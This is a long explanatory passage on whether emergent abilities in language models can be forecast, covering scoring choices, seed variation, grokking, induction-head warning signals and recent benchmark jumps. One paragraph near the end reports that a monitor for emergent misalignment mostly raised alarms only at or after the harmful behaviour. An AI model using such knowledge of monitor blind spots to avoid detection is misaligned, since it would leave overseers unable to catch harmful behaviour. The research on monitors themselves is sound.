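On a logarithmic scale of model size, the second curve has the same shape as the first but is shifted toward larger models. To get all L digits right as often as a smaller model gets one digit right, a model needs L^(1/a) times as many parameters. If a were 0.5, it would need 16 times as many for four digits. Success on short sums is then a warning sign for success on long ones, which fits the order in which GPT-3 models learned three-digit and longer sums.

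Deep Ganguli and colleagues measured language models' accuracy on three-digit addition in 2022, and *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), repeats the figures. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. As a rough check, if we treat each answer as three independent digits, the chance of getting each digit right was about 22%, 43% and 93%. That chance rose by 19 percentage points per doubling of size between the first two models and by 13 points per doubling between the last two. The share of correct answers therefore rose faster per doubling between the larger models, while the chance per digit rose slightly more slowly. The jump also looks larger than it was because nobody had tested a model between 13 and 175 billion parameters.

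### The tests of the mirage argument

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on the four GPT-3 models then publicly available from OpenAI, which ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. With all-or-nothing marking, scores on answers of four or five digits jumped as model size increased. When the researchers re-marked the same answers by edit distance, which counts how many pieces of text one must change, add or delete to correct an answer, the improvement looked smooth.

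A second experiment kept the all-or-nothing marking but used many more sums. All four models now scored above chance, and their accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as the formula predicts. This result is stronger than the first because it doesn't depend on replacing the original measure with a more lenient one.

They also looked beyond arithmetic to BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. At most 5 of its 39 preferred measures showed possible jumps. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand, over 92% appeared under two all-or-nothing measures. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option first. With so many combinations of task, measure and model family, a few would show a jump by chance.

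Finally, the researchers deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. The models' ability to reconstruct pictures improved smoothly with size, but when the researchers counted only the pictures with an error below a chosen cutoff, the same models seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.

In an article by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Schaeffer said that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The article suggested that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable new abilities in larger models. The paper itself is more careful, saying that some earlier claims of emergent abilities appear to be mirages, but not that language models cannot have such abilities.

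### What the smooth scores leave out

Wei and colleagues had already raised the scoring problem in 2022. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss on the correct answers fell with scale even among small models whose accuracy was near chance. But they added that this didn't explain why accuracy jumped or show at what scale it would. That limitation remains the main practical objection to the mirage argument. Someone who rescores old answers already knows which models succeeded and can look for a measure that rises steadily with scale up to those models. A forecaster has to choose the measure beforehand and know what value corresponds to success.

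Edit distance can be a poor measure of arithmetic ability. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. An answer of 2724 is only one edit away from correct, but it is wrong by 7,000. They also object to how Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the larger test's results. On a logarithmic axis, a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% looks like one more step along a line, although that rise is what makes the model useful to anyone who needs correct sums.

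Small gains in accuracy per step matter more for longer tasks. Suppose a job has 100 steps and every step must go right. A model that succeeds at each step 95% of the time finishes the job 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step it finishes 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it finishes 90% of the time. Someone watching only the score per step would see it rise from 95% to 99.9% and might conclude that little was happening. They could use that score to anticipate the jump in finished jobs only if they also knew how many steps the job has and how often the steps fail together.

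Some jumps may also remain when performance is measured differently. Berti and colleagues list several, including French-to-English translation, which improved suddenly on a score called BLEU. That example is weak because BLEU can change sharply even though it gives partial credit. It counts runs of words that a translation shares with a reference text, and Schaeffer and colleagues showed in simulations that it falls sharply after a small rise in the error rate per word.

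Multiple-choice exams provide better evidence. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, followed models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters through training. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, and on a Chinese exam called C-Eval, accuracy stayed at the 25% expected from guessing and then climbed. The probability the models gave to the correct option, a continuous score, also stayed flat and then rose. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found the same pattern in a probability-based score on MMLU and on a test of common sense.

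Another continuous measure, the Brier score, did improve while accuracy was still flat. It adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, so lower is better, but it can improve even if the model gets no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On questions with four options, a model that puts all its probability on one option at random has an average Brier score of 1.5. If it instead spreads its probability evenly across the options, the score drops to 0.75, though it still can't tell which answer is right. The early improvement may therefore not have been a warning sign.

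A flat average can also hide changes in performance. Berti and colleagues describe work by Wu and Lo, who sorted exam questions by difficulty. As models grew, scores on the hard questions fell and then rose, while scores on the easy ones rose, dipped and rose again. For a while the two trends cancelled out, and the average rose sharply only once both were rising. Splitting the questions by difficulty would have shown these changes while the average was still flat.

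### Forecasting from smaller models

The best test of whether a jump was foreseeable is to forecast it from earlier models. Researchers have tried this in at least three ways.

The first is to sample more answers to each question. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) let a model try each question up to 100,000 times, stopping once it succeeded. One success in 20,000 attempts gives an estimated success rate of 0.005%, where an ordinary test would show zero. They trained models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters, fitted a curve of the same form as the one above, and used it to forecast the performance of a model with 2.4 billion parameters.

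| Task | Forecast success rate | Actual success rate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code, first set of models | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
| Writing code, second set | 4.40% | 4.28% | 3% |
| Working out dates | 0.352% | 0.346% | 2% |
| Naming films from emoji | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

These are good forecasts of very low success rates, but they extrapolate only a short distance. The largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest. Since training text grew in proportion to model size, the larger model used about 2.6 times the compute.

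Hu and colleagues then tried eight tasks in which the model must pick up an unusual pattern from examples. In five of them, success rose faster than the curve allows, so a forecast from small models would have been too low. The other three had gaps in the data, because the smallest models never succeeded even with 100,000 attempts per question. The need to get several steps right can't explain the faster growth, because Hu and colleagues proved that if each step follows the curve, success on the whole task rises more slowly than the curve, since the hardest step eventually limits it. They suggest that a model may contain several circuits for a task, and that a better one takes over as the model grows.

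The method is also limited to tasks where guessing almost never succeeds. On a four-option exam, guessing alone averages 25%, and on 100 questions luck typically moves the score by about four percentage points either way. Repeated attempts at the same question don't help, because a model that knows nothing will soon pick the right letter.

Du and colleagues compared models by their pretraining loss, the average error a model makes in predicting the next piece of text during its main training. Models with the same loss performed alike, whatever their size. On four of twelve tests, the two exams and two versions of the GSM8K set of school maths problems, performance rose above chance only when the loss fell to about 2.2. At that loss, a model typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of about 11%. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models, all of which stayed close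 to chance on these four tests. Because none of them had been trained far enough, the later failures added little evidence to the first.

A developer who knows the threshold can use loss to see how far a new model is from it, much as Fermi could with his neutron readings, and loss itself is easy to forecast. But Fermi knew from theory where the critical point lay, whereas Du and colleagues found the 2.2 threshold by watching models cross it, so there is no such number for an ability that no model has yet shown. The threshold also depends on the training text. Berti and colleagues cite an experiment by Elhady and colleagues, who trained two copies of one model further on Basque, one of them with some English mixed in. The two became almost equally good at predicting Basque text, but the copy with English gained eight points on exam questions within 2,000 training steps, while the other's score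 never rose sharply.

Snell and colleagues tried to forecast the threshold before any model had crossed it. They used fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on examples of one task. Fine-tuned models began to beat random guessing at a higher loss, and so when they were weaker, than models that only saw a few examples in a prompt. With more training examples, this happened at an even higher loss. Snell and colleagues measured this shift for different amounts of data and extrapolated the trend to the few examples in a prompt.

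They fitted the trend on models with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tasks, the forecast threshold differed from the true one by at most 0.1 units of loss. They then left out the stronger of the small models to see how early the method would still have worked.

| Task | How far ahead the forecast worked, in compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU exam | 4.3 times |
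| School maths problems | 3.9 times |
| Judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times |
| Common-sense questions | 1.9 times |

If a developer raised training compute fourfold every year, the best of these forecasts would give about a year's notice and the worst less than six months. For tasks on which models already score above chance, Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI has forecast results at about 1,000 times the compute. So forecasts reach less far for tasks on which the ordinary score is still at chance.

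They also forecast the threshold for Llama 2 models on APPS, a set of hard programming problems. The model with 70 billion parameters solved 0.16% of them. The forecast threshold was about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion, but nobody could check it because Meta never released a Llama 2 model of that size. The example also shows how loose the success criterion can be. A gap of 0.15 in loss separated 70 billion parameters from 325 billion, so at that scale an error of 0.1 could mean missing the threshold by a factor of two or three in size.

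Even so, this is the most useful of the three methods for interpreting a null result, because it finds a signal in models that score no better than chance when prompted. Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning brings out an ability that was already there or speeds up its development. In either case, failure after fine-tuning is better evidence that the ability is far off than failure under prompting alone.

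### The dispute since 2025

Recent work is evidence that some jumps in ability are not caused by how tests are marked, and that some can be predicted. Berti and colleagues describe experiments by Gu and colleagues, who mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. Below a certain model size, or a certain share of biographies in the mix, a model memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above that threshold, memorisation rose rapidly. The change was sharp even on a continuous measure of loss. The threshold share varied with model size according to a simple power law, which also fitted facts that public models had learned from Wikipedia. An ability can therefore arrive suddenly and still be predictable, as the chain reaction in Chicago was.

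*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures changed abruptly at the same time, including the length of the words a model produces and the range of its vocabulary. One badly chosen score would not easily explain this. But the models were small, and a sudden change in vocabulary is very different from suddenly gaining a useful ability.

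Other evidence points to gradual change. Sun and Wang analysed 1,186 public models on six tests and 4,569 on six harder ones, and found no sharp jump in scores with size on any of the twelve. This shows that the few famous model families aren't typical of the whole population. It is weaker evidence about any single family, because a thousand differently trained models could each jump at a different size and their combined curve would still be smooth. A 2026 study by Zhao and colleagues found that even repeats of one training run can end up on different sides of a jump if they use different random seeds.

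Some researchers think that score curves can't settle whether an ability is emergent. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell argue that an ability is emergent only if the model has reorganised internally in a way that explains the new behaviour, and Berti and colleagues largely agree. Most of the 137 abilities that Wei listed have not yet been examined by that standard. The standard is reasonable for a theory of neural networks, but a developer deciding whether to train a larger model has the narrower problem of whether some measurement available today would differ if the ability were close.

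For multi-digit arithmetic, an available measurement could have given advance warning, and the apparent jump came mostly from strict marking, tests with few questions and large gaps in size between models. For exams like MMLU, prompting gave no clear advance signal even on continuous scores, but fine-tuning did. On Hu and colleagues' three hardest tasks, the smallest models gave no correct answers in 100,000 attempts per question.

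### A zero on a coarse test and a flat line on a fine one

These cases show why two tests that both find nothing can differ greatly as evidence. In the four-digit sums example, we can compare two invented hypotheses. The first is that the ability is close, and the model already gets each digit right 30% of the time. The second is that the ability isn't close, and the model gets each digit right 10% of the time by guessing.

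A coarse test sets 100 sums and marks whole answers. A model close to the ability scores zero 44% of the time and a guessing model 99% of the time, so a zero has a likelihood ratio of 0.45. It lowers a belief of 50% to 31%. A fine test sets only 25 of those sums but marks all 100 digits. Call the result flat if no more than 15 digits are right. This happens to the model close to the ability about once in 2,500 tests, and to the guessing model 96% of the time. The ratio is now about 0.0004, from a quarter of the questions. (Digits in one answer aren't fully independent, so a real test would be somewhat weaker.)

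That second figure is unrealistically good, because it assumes that models always improve on individual digits before they gain the ability. Suppose instead that one in five of the models close to the ability would show no early improvement on any digit.

| Result | Likelihood ratio if digits always improve first | Belief, starting from 50% | Likelihood ratio if one in five shows no early improvement | Belief, starting from 50% |
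|---|---|---|---|---|
| No whole sum right out of 100 | 0.45 | 31% | 0.56 | 36% |
| 15 or fewer digits right out of 100 | 0.0004 | 0.04% | 0.20 | 17% |

The coarse result hardly changes, since it was weak evidence to begin with. The fine result becomes much weaker evidence because some models, like the dead beacons of Flight 447, give no sign however many digits one marks. These models keep the ratio from falling below 0.2 and account for nearly all of the remaining 17%.

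People who disagree about what a score of zero on a coarse test means can therefore often resolve much of their disagreement by running a finer one, with more questions, partial credit, repeated attempts or fine-tuning. If scores on the finer test are also flat, the disagreement is about how often abilities arrive without first changing the chosen measure. Only a record of past abilities, including those that gave no early sign, can show how often that happens.

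Wei points out in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that language models are trained only to predict the next word well, without anyone specifying which abilities should result, and that nobody has tested every possible task. If nobody has thought to test an ability, there are no scores for it, not even zeros or a flat trend, so the absence of reported signs has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

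## Training the same small model many times

Developers have usually trained only one model of each size, including most of the models in the dispute over emergent abilities. If that model lacks an ability, models of that size may be unable to learn it, or they may learn it in only some training runs. To find out which, researchers train the same model again with different seeds, which set the random starting values of its parameters and often the order of its training text. Repeating a large training run is too expensive, so most of the evidence comes from small models.

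### One run or ten

Suppose 3 of 10 seeds acquire an ability at some model size, and the true chance is 30%. A single run then fails to show the ability 70% of the time. If models of this size could never learn it, every run would fail, so one failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.7. That lowers a 50% belief that they sometimes learn it only to 41%. Ten failures in ten runs have a ratio of 0.7^10, or 0.028, and lower the belief to 3%.

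| Chance that a run acquires the ability | One run shows nothing | Three runs show nothing | Ten runs show nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 70% | 34% | 3% |
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 35% |
| 3% | 97% | 91% | 74% |

Ten runs can therefore rule out a common ability but not a rare one. Three successes in ten runs also give only a loose estimate of the true chance, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 65%.

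Luck can also make a gradual trend look like a jump. Suppose a model's chance of acquiring an ability is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% at four increasing sizes, and a team trains one model of each size. The ability first appears at the smallest size 10% of the time, at the second 27%, at the third 38% and at the largest 23%. Different teams would report different thresholds, even though the chance rises steadily with size.

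### Learning to repeat a string

The best direct evidence concerns copying. Language models contain attention heads, components that determine which earlier pieces of text the model uses to predict the next one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes two that work together. A previous-token head records, for each piece of text, the piece just before it. An induction head uses those records to find where the current piece appeared earlier and copies what followed, so a model that has read "Captain Okafor" once will predict "Okafor" after the next "Captain". Induction heads form abruptly, early in training.

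Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for abilities of this kind in Pythia, a family of open language models. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. In one task, the model was given a string, then the same string without its last piece, and had to supply the missing piece. Some of the smaller models learned this early, some late, and some had not learned it when training ended after 143,000 steps. All ten runs learned it at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, and on average the larger models learned it sooner.

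A failure in one small Pythia model was poor evidence that models of its size could not do the task. Some of the failed runs might have succeeded with more training, since other runs of the same size succeeded well into training. More seeds can't fully settle this, because when training ended at step 143,000, a run that would have succeeded at step 200,000 looked the same as one that never would.

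Strict marking does not explain these jumps, because they also appear in a continuous score. Baherwani and colleagues tracked the probability that the model gave to the right answer, which stayed very low and then shot up between one saved checkpoint and the next, usually 1,000 steps apart. Someone watching it would have had almost no warning.

To see what had changed inside the model, they then ran the last checkpoint before the jump, but forced up to 16 selected heads to attend to the same places as they did in the checkpoint after it. The earlier model recovered most of the later one's performance. It already had the other components it needed, and mainly lacked the right attention patterns.

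This can't be used to forecast the jump, because the patterns came from a model that had already made it. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024) avoids that problem in some cases. It reports that image-generating models could produce certain new combinations of features thousands of training steps before ordinary prompts brought them out. Adjusting the model's internal representation of a concept was enough to produce them in all five runs. In such a case, failure to produce a combination with ordinary prompts is only weak evidence that the model can't produce it.

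Baherwani and colleagues also trained small models on artificial tasks in which they knew the correct attention pattern. In one, each cell in a row depended on three neighbouring cells in the row before. With rows of 512 cells, the models made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers nudged the attention heads towards the right cells, models of the same size learned almost immediately. A model's performance can therefore stay completely flat even when it needs only one change to learn the task.

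### Success that is all or nothing

Ten seeds are too few to show how results are distributed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small models at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed, with few in between. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure of error.

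As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of successful runs and their average accuracy rose gradually over the same range. Models with a single layer never managed the longer sums. The distribution changed abruptly only once, when highly successful runs appeared at three layers, well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

This lets developers look for warning signs at smaller sizes. At sizes where success is possible but not yet usual, a few lucky runs will show the ability. Ten runs of a model a tenth as large, on the same amount of text, use roughly as much compute as one run of the full model. If each small run has a 30% chance of success, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the ten will succeed. If the small model is too small to ever succeed, though, more runs won't help.

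Zhao and colleagues found similar groups in a larger model, Qwen2.5, with half a billion parameters. Training it from scratch 80 times was not feasible, so they replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random values and continued training on news text mixed with questions from the MMLU exam. When exam questions made up 5% of the mix, most copies scored close to zero. At 10% they split into one group near zero and another at 25% or above, and above 20% all 80 copies were in the higher group. Since guessing gives 25%, the split mostly reflects whether a copy had learned to answer with a letter at all. That is a modest skill, but a model without it would show no knowledge on a test that requires it, even if it had some.

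### Averages hide most of the variation

Other repeated runs look much more stable. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which released most of the Pythia runs, found that average accuracy on standard tests was generally consistent across seeds. Only two of the 50 runs stood out, and the training loss had spiked in both. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports averages of 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5 for three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model.

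Despite these results, particular abilities could still differ widely between runs. In the Pythia runs, models of the same size with different seeds agreed only moderately on individual questions, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. An average over many questions can stay the same even when different runs get different questions right. A developer can rely on a single run to tell whether a new model will do about as well as the last one on a broad exam, but a single run is a much less reliable guide to a specific ability near the model size at which it first appears.

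Larger models can vary too. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model that differed only in their seed. The share of responses without the required answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. The length of the models' reasoning hardly differed between runs, so the amount of variation depended on the measure.

### Grokking

Sometimes a network memorises its training examples, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly gets those right too. This is called grokking. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a one-layer network that learned addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. The network was trained on 30% of all possible sums.

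Researchers took the trained network apart and found that it represented numbers as angles and added them by rotation. They used this to build a measure of progress. They removed the few wave frequencies that the rotation method used and checked how much worse the network did on its training examples. If the network was relying on memory, removing those frequencies would do little harm.

The network memorised its examples in about the first 1,400 passes through the data. From then until about pass 9,400, its loss on new sums stayed flat, but removing the frequencies used by the rotation method hurt its performance more and more. So the rotation method was forming for about 85% of the time before the jump. The jump came when the network lost its memorised answers, by which time the rotation method was largely complete.

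Nanda and colleagues knew of no critical value for this measure, so they could not predict when the jump would come. They had also built the measure from the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such methods, describes this as typical. Like the loss threshold for exam questions, a measure built this way is little help in predicting an ability that no network has yet acquired.

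The circular arrangement of numbers that Nanda and colleagues found may not carry over even to a slightly different network. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained a model of only 11,856 parameters on similar arithmetic and looked for this arrangement. It was missing even in models that had learned to add, so someone who relied on it as a warning sign would have found nothing whether or not the model learned.

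Ootani also shows that repeated runs can miss what a model could learn from more data. On one task, none of ten seeds succeeded when the model trained on about 8% of the possible examples, which looked like a limit on what it could learn. With 30% of the examples, all ten succeeded. The ten failures were strong evidence that the smaller training set was inadequate, but hardly any evidence about the model's capacity.

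Near the boundary, tiny rounding differences can decide whether a run succeeds. Ootani trained 300 seeds twice, changing only the number of processor threads, which alters the order in which a computer adds numbers and so how it rounds them. The result changed for 49 seeds, but the overall success rate was stable, going from 74 successes to 81. Away from the boundary, seeds matter less. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) reports that the time to grokking typically varied by about 8% between seeds, and by 18% in a set-up where chance could decide whether grokking happened within the training budget.

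These are toy networks, but something similar may happen in language models. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) reports delayed generalisation for five kinds of grammatical rule during ordinary training on text.

### Forecasting the jump in each run

Induction heads are a better test of forecasting, because researchers know which component comes first. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) found that two training settings largely determine when these heads form. Doubling the batch size (the number of text samples per training step) cuts the number of steps needed by about 23%, and doubling the length of each sample cuts it by about 35%. Model size makes no significant difference. But the paper's equation for when the heads form gives the same answer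 for every seed, so it can't predict differences in timing between runs that differ only in their seed.

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried to predict the remaining variation. Howe trained 30 two-layer models on an artificial language with identical settings but different random seeds. The models began to copy repeated sequences well between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The forecast raised an alarm once the previous-token head's score passed a set level.

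The alarm came before the jump in all 30 runs, with a median lead of 975 steps, or about 15% of the training up to that point. Runs with earlier alarms also jumped earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977. (A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.) The models' copying improved slightly before the jump, but this improvement did not predict when the jump came, with a correlation of −0.03.

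Howe then fixed the rule in advance, predicting a jump between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm, and tested it on new runs. The prediction was right for 10 out of 10 runs of a wider model and 9 out of 10 in a new language. The 300-step window compares with a spread of 1,750 steps between the original seeds, so the alarm narrowed the predicted timing about sixfold.

Halving the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, more than doubled the previously fixed gap between the alarm and the jump. Across 80 runs, the alarm typically came 84% of the way to the jump. Multiplying the alarm time by a fixed range of factors then gave a forecast window that contained the jump in all five runs at a new learning rate.

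### How much a missing signal is worth

With the best possible threshold, training loss put the runs in order as well as the previous-token head did, but its median lead was only 50 steps. Suppose someone checks a run every 1,000 steps to see whether the jump will come before the next check. If it will, and is equally likely to come at any point in between, a signal with a lead of 975 steps will be missing at the current check 2.5% of the time, and one with a lead of 50 steps will be missing 95% of the time.

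If neither signal gives false alarms, those figures are also the likelihood ratios of a null result. The absence of the internal signal lowers a 50% probability of a jump to about 2%, while the absence of the loss signal lowers it only to 49%. Both signals track the same event, but only the internal one appears early enough for the checks to catch it reliably. Checking loss every 50 steps would catch far more of the jumps, but with hardly any notice.

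The 2% figure is too low, because 30 successes in 30 runs are compatible with a true miss rate of almost 10%, by the exact version of the rule of three. With that miss rate, the belief falls only to about 11%, which is still a large change for one observation.

Howe also measured false alarms. In 15 further runs, the models could not learn induction, either because the training text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer, and the rule gave no false alarms. Howe then designed a harder language in which knowing the previous piece of text was useful in itself, and blocked induction in ten runs. The previous-token head formed in all ten, so the rule gave a false alarm each time, and an alarm in that language was no evidence that induction was coming.

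Requiring two signals at the same check, the previous-token head and some early improvement in copying, fixed the problem. This combination gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. In ten runs that could learn induction, the order in which the combined signal appeared matched the order of the jumps exactly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. The early behavioural improvement was therefore a useful check on the internal signal, although it had been useless for timing in the simpler language.

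Requiring two signals usually makes the absence of an alarm weaker evidence against a sudden capability gain, because the alarm fails if either signal is missing. If each signal independently catches 90% of cases, both together catch 81%, and the likelihood ratio of a null result rises from 0.1 to 0.19. Howe's ten runs showed no such drop in detection, but ten runs are too few to rule it out.

Other internal signals have a mixed record. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports one that came before the ability in all 54 combinations of hard task, model size and seed. In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026), a signal that came before grokking in one type of network also appeared in another type that never grokked. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tested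 an internal monitor for harmful behaviour that develops during further training. Of 24 alarms, 4 came before the behaviour, 16 came at the same checkpoint and 4 came after it. A monitor like that can confirm what a model is doing now, but the absence of an alarm is little evidence about what the model will do at the next checkpoint.

Howe's evidence is also narrow. It comes from one author, and the forecasts of individual runs cover one ability in two-layer models. Howe did find that the previous-token head formed before copying in three families of public models. In one OLMo-2 checkpoint, for example, the head had formed but copying was still absent. But Howe had only one run of each set-up, so could not test whether the signal predicts differences between seeds in those models.

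Induction is a favourable case because researchers already understood its mechanism and could block it. For most abilities that worry developers, nobody knows which internal component forms first, and the developer has one large run with no blocked version to compare it with. Howe suggests building a library of blocked runs, which would at least give the false-alarm rate. Finding the component to watch is harder, and until someone finds it, a flat internal reading may be no more informative than a flat test score.

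## Tests that went from near zero to solved in 2025 and 2026

AI scores on several well-known tests rose from near zero to nearly perfect in 2025 and 2026, some within months, while scores on other tests stayed near zero. Together, these tests provide a small record of what has followed low scores.

### ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

On 25 March 2026, the foundation ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games without instructions. Players must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score compares a player's number of moves with a human baseline, so winning in more moves earns less. People could solve every game, but the leading AI models scored under 1%.

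The launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), attributed that gap to weak exploration, planning and reasoning. A survey from the same month, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), concluded that even systems that did well on static puzzles lacked the autonomous learning abilities central to human intelligence. That was a poor guide to the models available in September, though it may have been a fair description of those available in March.

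| Date in 2026 | Model | Score, standard setup | Odds compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 1 May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | |
| About 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 3.8 times |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 5.5 times |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 5.1 times |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 3.9 times |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 2.2 times |

Most of these scores come from ARC Prize's own results and posts. The last one comes from *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. With a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, GPT-6 Astra had already scored 99.9% in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November, compared with 70.3% on the standard setup.

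The last column shows each score as odds, treating the score as a chance of success. On that scale the rise looks much steadier, with the odds doubling about every two weeks from May to early September. A forecaster on 9 July who extended a straight line from GPT-5.5's score through GPT-5.6 Sol's would have predicted 49% for 2 September.

This forecaster has the benefit of hindsight, though, because I chose the odds scale knowing the later results. The first two scores are also close to noise. ARC Prize's private set had 55 games, so 1.5% is less than a full score on one game. An earlier paper in the series, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), advised readers not to treat scores below 5% on that test as meaningful. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* shows that it also reworded its standard prompt around the start of June to encourage models to carry notes forward, which may explain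 part of the early rise. In March, a forecaster would have had only a score near zero and could not have drawn a trend line.

### Earlier puzzles and mathematics

The observer did have two earlier tests from the same series to go by. Both use puzzles made of coloured grids, in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. François Chollet, who devised them, wrote in a statement quoted by Willison (2024) that language models took four years to get from 0% to 5% on ARC-AGI-1. OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7% in December 2024.

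ARC Prize released the harder ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, and o3 scored 3.0% on it that May. By December, according to ARC Prize, the best commercial model scored 37.6%, and a system that made a model refine its answers scored 54%. The record in November 2026 was 95.8%. The gains in 2025 alone gave an observer in March 2026 some reason to doubt that a near-zero score on the next test in the series would last.

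FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. The best models solved 2% of them when it came out in November 2024, 24% after o3 appeared, and about 41% at the end of 2025. By September 2026 they solved 94% (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

AI had failed to solve famous open problems for much longer. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks. In September, OpenAI published an AI's solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Todd notes that by October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

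Whether AI has solved a famous problem is a very coarse test, because the answer stays no until the ability has arrived. FrontierMath was a finer test, and AI scored 41% on it about nine months before the Navier–Stokes result. But people disagreed about whether this was a warning sign. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%, partly because he thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. Nobody had a past case they could use to estimate that gap.

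### Tests that stayed low

Models have improved far less at judging research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and compared their choices with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Sarah Wang, November 2026) repeated the test with newer models. Two scored near chance and one scored below it.

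This is a fairly informative null result. A model with a true accuracy of 60% would score 50% or less on 92 pairs only about 3% of the time, and a model with human-level accuracy would almost never do so. The original 60% score was weak evidence of ability, because a model that guesses does that well about 4% of the time, and the best of several guessing models does so more often.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found something similar when it asked models to design new tests of AI. Its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

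These scores may lag because developers improve models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers and is easiest to use where a computer can check them. This is some reason to expect judgement to improve more slowly. But people also had plausible explanations for the low scores on ARC-AGI-3, and "no useful design" is the kind of all-or-nothing mark that can hide early progress in arithmetic.

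### How often a near-zero score has risen

The table covers tests on which leading language models scored under 5% around the time of the test's release, and shows whether any AI system passed 50% within a year. This rule selects tests using only what people knew at launch. Choosing only tests that were later solved would prove little, for the same reason that studying only collapsed populations does.

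| Test | Released | Early score | Above half within a year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | 0% | No, it took about five years |
| FrontierMath | November 2024 | 2% | No, 41% after 13 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3% | Yes, within nine months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Under 1% | Yes, within six months |
| Designing AI tests (METR) | November 2026 | None useful | Too early to tell |

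TASTE doesn't qualify, because guessing alone gives 50%, and Epoch AI's work tasks led to a verdict rather than a comparable score.

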